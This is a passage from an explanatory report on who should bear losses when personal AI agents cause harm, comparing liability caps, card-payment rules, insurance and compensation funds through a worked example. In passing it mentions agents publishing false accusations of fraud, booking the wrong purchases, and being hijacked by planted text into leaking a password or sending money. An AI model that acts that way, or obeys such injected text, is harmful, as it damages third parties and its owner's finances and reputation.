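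Ball would also limit or remove most tort liability for companies that make the underlying models, relying mainly on contracts. One reader replied on Hyperdimensional that this misses the main question, because a negligent developer and an injured third party have no contract. The reply seems decisive in the case of Dana's rival, who would bear the loss if the law protected the owner for not understanding the technology and the developer because it has a contract with the owner.

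Litigation costs are a weaker basis for choosing between the rules. Strict liability makes each case simpler because nobody has to prove carelessness, but it also gives more victims a claim, and Shavell acknowledges that this might lead to too many expensive disputes. Many harms caused by personal agents will be too small to justify a lawsuit under either rule. If an agent causes $100 of harm to each of a thousand people, neither rule will have much effect unless the victims can sue together.

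### Rules that charge both the owner and the developer

An owner can supervise an AI agent and a developer can improve it, so several economists have modelled both decisions together. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a manufacturer that decides how many situations its AI can handle without human help, and a user who may not be paying attention. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) models a producer and a user who can both take care, and compares strict liability, negligence and hybrid rules that treat the producer and user differently.

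In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, a person gets a recommendation from an AI system and can pay to check it, though the check may miss an error. The developer can spend money on accuracy, but the person cannot see how much it spent. If the person is liable for harm, they have the right incentives to check and act sensibly, but the developer has no incentive to spend on accuracy. If the developer is liable, it spends more, but the person has less incentive to check. In the model, liability for the person is better only when it is essential to get them to check. Liability for the developer is better once the technology is accurate enough that society can do without the checking.

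In the model, a better basic technology can also make things worse for a while, because people stop checking before it is safe to stop. And if people become better at checking, the developer may spend less on accuracy.

The model fits an agent that asks before it posts better than one that posts on its own, because in the model a person always makes the final decision. Still, the experiment with the paid testers bears directly on the model's main condition. If people catch about one dangerous act in seven, making owners liable produces little useful checking, and the case for developer liability becomes much stronger.

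A hybrid rule can produce the best available outcome in the invented example. Suppose the developer is strictly liable unless the owner failed to confirm, in which case the owner is liable, and the fix does little for an unsupervised agent. The developer makes the fix because doing so lowers its expected cost per user from $250 to $150, and it adds that $150 to the price. Dana confirms as long as she has more than $10,000 to lose. Her total cost is $350, so she keeps the agent, which is worth $400.

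The rule still fails for owners who have less than $10,000. De Chiara and colleagues mention an older model by Hay and Spier, in which a manufacturer may have to cover whatever its customers cannot pay. If Dana had $5,000 and did not confirm, the developer's expected liability would be 2% of the remaining $45,000, or $900 a year. The developer would have a strong reason to sell her an agent whose confirmation step she could not switch off, but it would have no such influence over an owner who runs free software at home.

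## Liability caps, insurance and compensation funds

Under strict liability, Dana could owe $50,000 for one sentence that she neither wrote nor read. If she confirms payments and posts, the chance of this is 0.5% a year, so the expected cost is $250. Most individuals would rather lose $250 for certain than take a 0.5% chance of losing $50,000, but Shavell treats the two as equivalent because he assumes that people are indifferent to risk. A developer with a million such customers can expect about 5,000 claims a year and cover them by adding $250 to each customer's price. Dana will lose either nothing or most of her savings, and she cannot tell whether her own chance of a claim is 0.5% or 5%.

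If liability were capped, an owner would know the most she could owe for her agent's unlawful acts, and an insurer could sell her a policy covering that amount. Bankruptcy already provides a similar limit for people with few assets, so a cap mainly helps owners with more assets.

### What a cap does to care

Under strict liability with a cap of C dollars, leaving the agent unsupervised costs Dana 0.02C a year in expected damages, and confirming costs her 200 + 0.005C.

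| Cap | Cost without supervision | Cost with confirmation | Cheaper for Dana | Left on the victim, per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200 | $250 | No supervision | $40,000 |
| $20,000 | $400 | $300 | Confirmation | $30,000 |
| None | $1,000 | $450 | Confirmation | Nothing, if she can pay |

Confirmation is cheaper once the cap exceeds about $13,333, which is also the amount of assets she needed for strict liability to make her careful.

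The $20,000 cap keeps the owner careful but makes the agent look cheaper than it is. Counting the harm to strangers, the agent still costs $450 a year, but she pays only $300. She will therefore keep using it even if it is worth only $310 to her, and the victims in effect pay the other $150.

The break-even cap also rises with the cost of supervision. If confirming took $400 of Dana's time instead of $200, the cap would have to be above $26,667. An agent that posts all day takes longer to supervise than one that buys tickets twice a month, so a single cap for all owners will tend to be too low for the agents that need the most supervision.

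A legislator could avoid this by making the cap conditional. Suppose an owner who confirms owes at most $10,000, and any other owner owes the full loss. Confirming then costs Dana $250, and doing nothing costs her $1,000. Even a low cap gives her a reason to take care if she loses the cap by being careless and has more than about $12,500 to lose. But when the cap applies, the victim still bears $40,000 of each loss.

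### Lost cards and disobedient agents

The caps that most people already rely on are those for stolen cards. For debit cards and bank accounts in the United States, the limits are in a federal rule called Regulation E, and eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* gives the official wording. They depend on how quickly the customer reports the problem:

| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
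|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised payment | No limit on later payments that an earlier report would have stopped |

This cap is conditional. The limit rises the longer a customer waits to report a theft, because the customer can do little else about it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* states that banks cannot raise the limits by contract. The limit for credit cards is $50, but the major card networks promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains. Merchant fees help to fund that promise.

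These caps protect the customer whose card is stolen, who is the victim, while a bank or merchant with many customers absorbs the rest of the loss. A cap on Dana's liability to a stranger, such as a small firm, would instead leave the victim to absorb the rest.

Whether the limits help an owner whose agent has overspent depends on what counts as "unauthorised". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. A "person" is a human or an organisation. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or password, until the consumer tells the bank that that person may no longer use it. If a cardholder lends the card to a relative who overspends, the cardholder is liable for the full amount.

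There are at least three ways to fit an agent into that definition:

- The agent is Dana's tool, so Dana made the payment herself, and it was not unauthorised.
- The developer is an organisation to which Dana gave her card details, so she is in the position of the cardholder with the extravagant relative. She is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop.
- The developer made the payment without her authority, and she never gave it her card, because she only stored the details in a browser on her own computer. The limits might then apply.

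The third reading helps Dana, but it is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's view, in the Amazon case, that an agent working in the user's browser is the user's tool. Even if she overcame that objection, the bank could point out that she received four concert tickets, which looks like a benefit.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats liability between customer and bank as largely settled. On its account, customers who hand over credentials are liable for the resulting payments unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association says only that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, and notes that the bank must prove a payment was authorised. Lande (2026), a lawyer writing for banks, warns instead that AI agents could "dramatically increase bank liability". In November 2026 Chargeflow, which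 sells payment-dispute services, found no CFPB guidance on AI agents. Goodwin's reading seems the best prediction for an agent that misjudges an errand, because the rule about relatives is so similar.

The liability cap is harder to apply when an agent has been hijacked. The CFPB's official comments treat a payment as unauthorised if the person making it got the card or password from the consumer by fraud. If planted text tricks Dana's agent into revealing her password and a thief then uses it, she has a fair claim to the $50 limit on her liability. If the same text makes the agent send the money itself, the bank can argue that only her own agent made the payment.

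Dana would have slightly more protection with a credit card. The $50 limit does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that went too far. But a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects people to make these claims even when they merely dislike their agent's choice, and expects merchants to bear the loss in practice. If Dana describes her complaint honestly, it is weak, because the seller delivered the Friday tickets that the order specified.

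Visa requires companies that offer agentic payments to register, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. These rules cover only payments on Visa's network. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments over newer systems, such as cryptocurrency networks, that lack the same protections.

British rules raise the same difficulty. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes it as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons thinks the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave. HM Treasury asked in a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026 whether the rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents.

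### Ships and reactors

Shipping law has the oldest cap still in regular use. Under an American statute of 1851, a shipowner can limit its liability to the value of the ship, plus the freight due for the voyage, if the accident happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge". At the time, an owner could hardly supervise a captain and crew who were out of reach for months.

In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. The ship's owner and operator asked the court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship. They later paid the federal government $102 million (Insurance Journal, 2026) and agreed to pay Maryland $2.25 billion, more than 50 times the cap they had claimed. The state settled after examining the companies' resources, including their insurance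 limits, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). Those resources, rather than the ship's value, probably determined how much Maryland could get.

An owner loses the cap when the fault is its own. Lawyers for the city of Baltimore argued that a criminal conviction of the Dali companies would end the companies' right to the cap, according to The Maritime Executive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its owner, Transocean, tried to limit its liability to about $27 million, lost, and settled for $1.4 billion, the same publication reports. But an owner can keep the cap even if it was somewhat careless. The USITC, the US trade commission, describes a fishing vessel that hit an oil platform while its crew was dealing with a broken refrigeration system. The owner could have given the crew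 better procedures for avoiding collisions, but the court attributed the accident to a navigational error and upheld the cap.

Even without a cap, many people harmed by an accident may get nothing. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, reports that a federal judge dismissed most of the claims for economic loss from the Dali's collision with the bridge. Dana's rival, whose lost sales are also a purely financial loss, has a similar problem.

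Neither part of the shipping rule, the cap at the ship's value or the exception for an owner's "privity or knowledge", would suit personal agents. A damaged ship can still be worth millions, but a copy of an agent is worth nothing to a victim. The exception would protect the owner in the matplotlib case, who told the agent not to ask, better than an owner who read every post. A conditional cap for agents would have to depend on facts a court can check from outside, such as whether the owner had switched off the confirmation step or ignored a complaint.

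US law caps the liability of nuclear operators and requires them to guarantee the money up to the cap. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor's operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors in the country must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses. The limit applies even if an operator was careless, but every operator has money at stake in the others' safety, and they inspect one another's plants through an industry institute. Unlimited liability does little for victims unless someone has made sure that the defendant can pay. Japan does not cap operators' liability, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the operator could not pay, and the government had to supply the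 money.

### The European Parliament's proposal

The European Parliament (2020) asked the European Commission for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. According to Lexgo, liability would be capped at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or for significant non-physical harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. Like drivers, operators would have to carry liability insurance, with cover for those amounts.

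The caps would not have changed what Dana does in the example, because they are far above $50,000. They were set so that insurers would know how much cover to sell. This is probably the best use of a cap, since ordinary accidents are still fully compensated and rare disasters remain insurable.

Private owners could have been operators. The Parliament meant to cover both a "frontend" operator, who primarily decides on the use of the system, and a "backend" operator, who keeps influencing it, for example through updates. Dana looks like a frontend operator and her developer like a backend operator. They would have been jointly liable and shared the cost according to how much control each had.

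Her agent would probably not have been on the list of high-risk systems. For other systems, the Parliament wanted fault-based liability, with the operator presumed to be at fault unless they could show they had taken proper care. But an unlisted system that caused repeated incidents with serious harm would have come under strict liability. That is a little like the rule for a dog that has bitten before, except that one agent's record could count against everyone who uses the same product.

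The Commission never proposed this regulation, and the AI Liability Directive that it proposed later relied on fault.

### A fund for the agent's debts

A Roman master's liability for an enslaved person's business dealings was limited to a fund called the *peculium*, which legally remained the master's property. A master who had profited from a deal owed the profit as well. He could normally deduct what the enslaved person owed him before other creditors were paid. But a master who knew that the person was trading with the fund lost this priority and had to share with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed.

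Several writers have proposed reviving the idea without the slavery. In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo called it a "digital peculium". The owner would set aside a sum for the agent's dealings, other parties could check the amount before dealing with the agent, and the owner's other property would be protected. Dana can already come close to this by giving her agent a $600 prepaid card.

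Limiting liability to a fund works for contracts because the other side can look at the fund and decide whether to trade, but the firm that Dana's agent accuses of fraud doesn't get that choice. A $600 fund would also give Dana almost no reason to supervise the agent, since doing nothing would cost her $12 a year in expected losses and confirming its actions would cost her $203.

Roman law did not limit a master's liability for wrongs to the peculium, the fund he let an enslaved person manage. If an enslaved person injured somebody or damaged property, the master could either pay the damages or hand the person over to the victim. A master who had known about the wrong and could have prevented it had no such choice and had to pay. Handing over a copy of a program would compensate nobody, so only this last rule is worth borrowing for AI agents.

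### What insurance does to care

Insurance removes the owner's risk of ruin without leaving the loss on the victim. For the $50,000 harm, a premium that just covers expected claims is $1,000 a year for an unsupervised agent and $250 for one whose owner confirms. Dana's total is $450 if she confirms, including the $200 cost of confirming, and $1,000 if she doesn't. These equal her expected costs under uncapped strict liability. The victim receives the full $50,000 even if Dana owns nothing.

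Now suppose that the insurer cannot tell which owners supervise their agents and charges everyone the same. Confirming costs Dana $200 and saves her nothing, so she stops. If the insurer had set the premium at $250, expecting its customers to confirm, it would lose $750 a year on each of them. It would have to raise the premium to $1,000, and Dana would then give up the agent, which is worth only $400 to her. Insurers call this problem moral hazard.

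One answer is a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. It gives the customer the same incentives as a cap of that size, so Dana would confirm only if it were above $13,333, which is a very large deductible for a household.

The insurer could instead observe the agent by asking the developer whether the confirmation step is on, how much the agent can spend and whether it can publish. These settings are better evidence than a record of clicks, because people approve things they have not read, as Anthropic's paid testers did. The insurer could also set premiums by model, as car insurers charge more for some cars than for others. The wide gaps between models in Gray Swan's cheating test suggest these premiums would differ a lot. This would give owners a reason to choose safer models and developers a reason to build them.

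Owners with little money have no reason to buy insurance. If Dana had $5,000 and confirmed, she would expect to lose $25 a year of her own money, while a policy would cost $250. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

### The market in 2026

Insurers have so far spent more effort on excluding AI than on covering it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that most American insurers draw on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial liability policies, which Carrier Management (2026) describes:

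| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" |
| CG 40 48 | "Personal and advertising injury" only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from the policyholder's products and finished work |

"Personal and advertising injury" is the part of a business policy that normally covers defamation. If Dana ran an events company and her insurer had adopted either of the first two forms, the policy would not cover the company for the false post.

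The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. The exclusion reportedly applies to any use of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

It is unclear how many insurers will use these forms. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, reports that seven insurers account for over 60% of the filings with state regulators, with Liberty Mutual and AXA making up almost 28%. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not oblige it to. Carrier Management reports that Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption. But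 she thinks some insurers may prefer to charge more for the risk, because a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to businesses that use it everywhere.

An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may cover it by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Fenwick's examples are cyber policies that could pay for a data breach involving an AI system and technology policies that could pay for software failures. Silent cover is the clearest case of flat-rate insurance, because the insurer has not considered the agent. Excluding AI ends silent cover, but it makes owners more careful only if they know they have lost their cover and have something to lose.

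The ISO forms are for businesses, so they do not affect Dana's household policy. A standard American homeowner's policy covers liability for injury and property damage, so it would help if her agent flooded a neighbour's flat. Defamation usually requires an optional extra or an "umbrella" policy. That extra typically excludes statements the customer knew to be false, but Dana did not know about her agent's statement, so she would have a reasonable claim. No ordinary household policy would refund tickets booked for the wrong night.

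For the tickets, the closest thing to insurance is American Express' promise to protect customers against mistaken purchases by registered agents. Fortune (2026) reported the promise in April and noted that few people yet shopped this way. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* requires the agent to be registered and to send the company details of the purchase that the customer approved. Before claiming, the customer must try to return the goods where possible. The company may refuse a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for something "really nice".

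If Dana's agent had met those conditions, her instruction would have been easy to verify, because a Friday ticket is not a Saturday one. She would get back the $580 and any other reasonable charges that followed directly from the error. An instruction such as "Do what it takes" would probably not support a claim. Unlike a flat-rate policy, the promise gives owners a reason to write precise instructions and developers a reason to register. But the company has only announced future cover, and it may change the terms at any time. The promise also covers only the owner's loss, so the rival would get nothing.

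Businesses can buy slightly more cover than individual owners can. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims arising from AI tools that perform worse than the insurer expected when it assessed them. An insurer can price that risk because it has tested the tool on a known task. A personal agent's tasks vary from day to day, and nobody yet has years of claims from which to calculate a premium. The European Parliament foresaw this problem in 2020 and feared that insurers left to themselves would sell everyone the same overpriced policy.

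### Deposits, compulsory cover and funds

An agent, or its owner, could also put down money before it acts. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes that agents trade through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it when set conditions are met. Such a program could have held Dana's $580 until the seller supplied seats for Saturday. Since agents own nothing, Xu would also let them stake their reputation as collateral, which they would lose if they defaulted. This is a weak threat if the owner can start again with a new agent and a clean record.

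Neither arrangement protects strangers, who are not parties to the contract. A website could require a deposit before it lets an agent publish, but the deposit would have to be above $13,333 to make Dana confirm. At 5% interest, tying up that much money would cost her about $667 a year. Insurance gives her the same incentive for much less money.

Compulsory insurance works only if somebody can check that owners have it. The police can check a car's number plate, but an agent on a home computer has no equivalent. The simplest approach is to require cover as part of the developer's subscription. The developer already knows how the owner has set up the agent, but a premium of $250 a year would roughly double the price of a $20-a-month plan. Owners who run free software at home would avoid the requirement, as would those whose developer is in a country that does not enforce it.

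Some victims would therefore have no insurer to claim from, as already happens with some road accidents. Every EU country must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. A similar fund would suit the matplotlib case, in which the victim cannot name the owner. The claimant would still have to prove that an agent caused the harm, which could be hard because a false post looks much the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

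A fund can also replace lawsuits. Haykel calls such no-fault schemes the "net", as opposed to the "stick" of liability, because they pay victims quickly without anyone having to prove fault. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax on each dose. It uses a list of recognised injuries. Drawing up such a list for AI agents would be harder, because the harms they cause range from deleted photographs to ruined reputations.

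A no-fault fund also gives nobody a reason to take care unless safer contributors pay less. The vaccine tax does not depend on a manufacturer's safety record, but regulators test vaccines before they can be sold, and nobody tests personal agents in that way. Charging developers according to the claims their own agents cause would give them a reason to make improvements such as the $100 fix. It would also meet the European Parliament's objection to paying for such a scheme with public money.

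### The designs side by side

The table uses the $50,000 example under strict liability. It assumes that Dana can pay whatever she owes and that insurers and funds charge only enough to cover claims. In the last row, she owes the full $50,000 if she doesn't confirm. If she does, she owes at most $10,000, and a fund pays the victim the other $40,000 and charges it to the developer whose agent caused the harm.

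| Design | What Dana does if she uses the agent | What the victim receives | Her yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | Confirms | $50,000 | $450 |
| $10,000 cap | Does not supervise | $10,000 | $200 |
| $20,000 cap | Confirms | $20,000 | $300 |
| $10,000 cap for owners who confirm | Confirms | $10,000 | $250 |
| Insurance priced by supervision | Confirms | $50,000 | $450 |
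| Insurance at a flat price | Does not supervise | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 cap for owners who confirm, plus a fund that charges developers | Confirms | $50,000 | $350 |

The plain caps look cheap to Dana because victims bear the losses above the cap. The last design keeps costs low by giving the developer a reason to make the fix. Without the fix, the developer would owe the fund an expected $200 a year for each owner who confirms. With it, the developer pays $100 for the fix and $40 to the fund, and adds that $140 to the price. Dana's total cost is then $350, made up of the $140, $200 for confirming and $10 in expected damages. She keeps the agent because it is worth $400 to her, and she could insure her remaining $10,000 risk for about $10 a year.

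A compensation fund financed by a levy on software needs a developer it can charge. An owner who runs a free model at home pays no levy, so other people would have to pay for that agent's victims through their subscriptions. Insured drivers already pay for uninsured ones in this way, but the police limit that cost by taking uninsured cars off the road.
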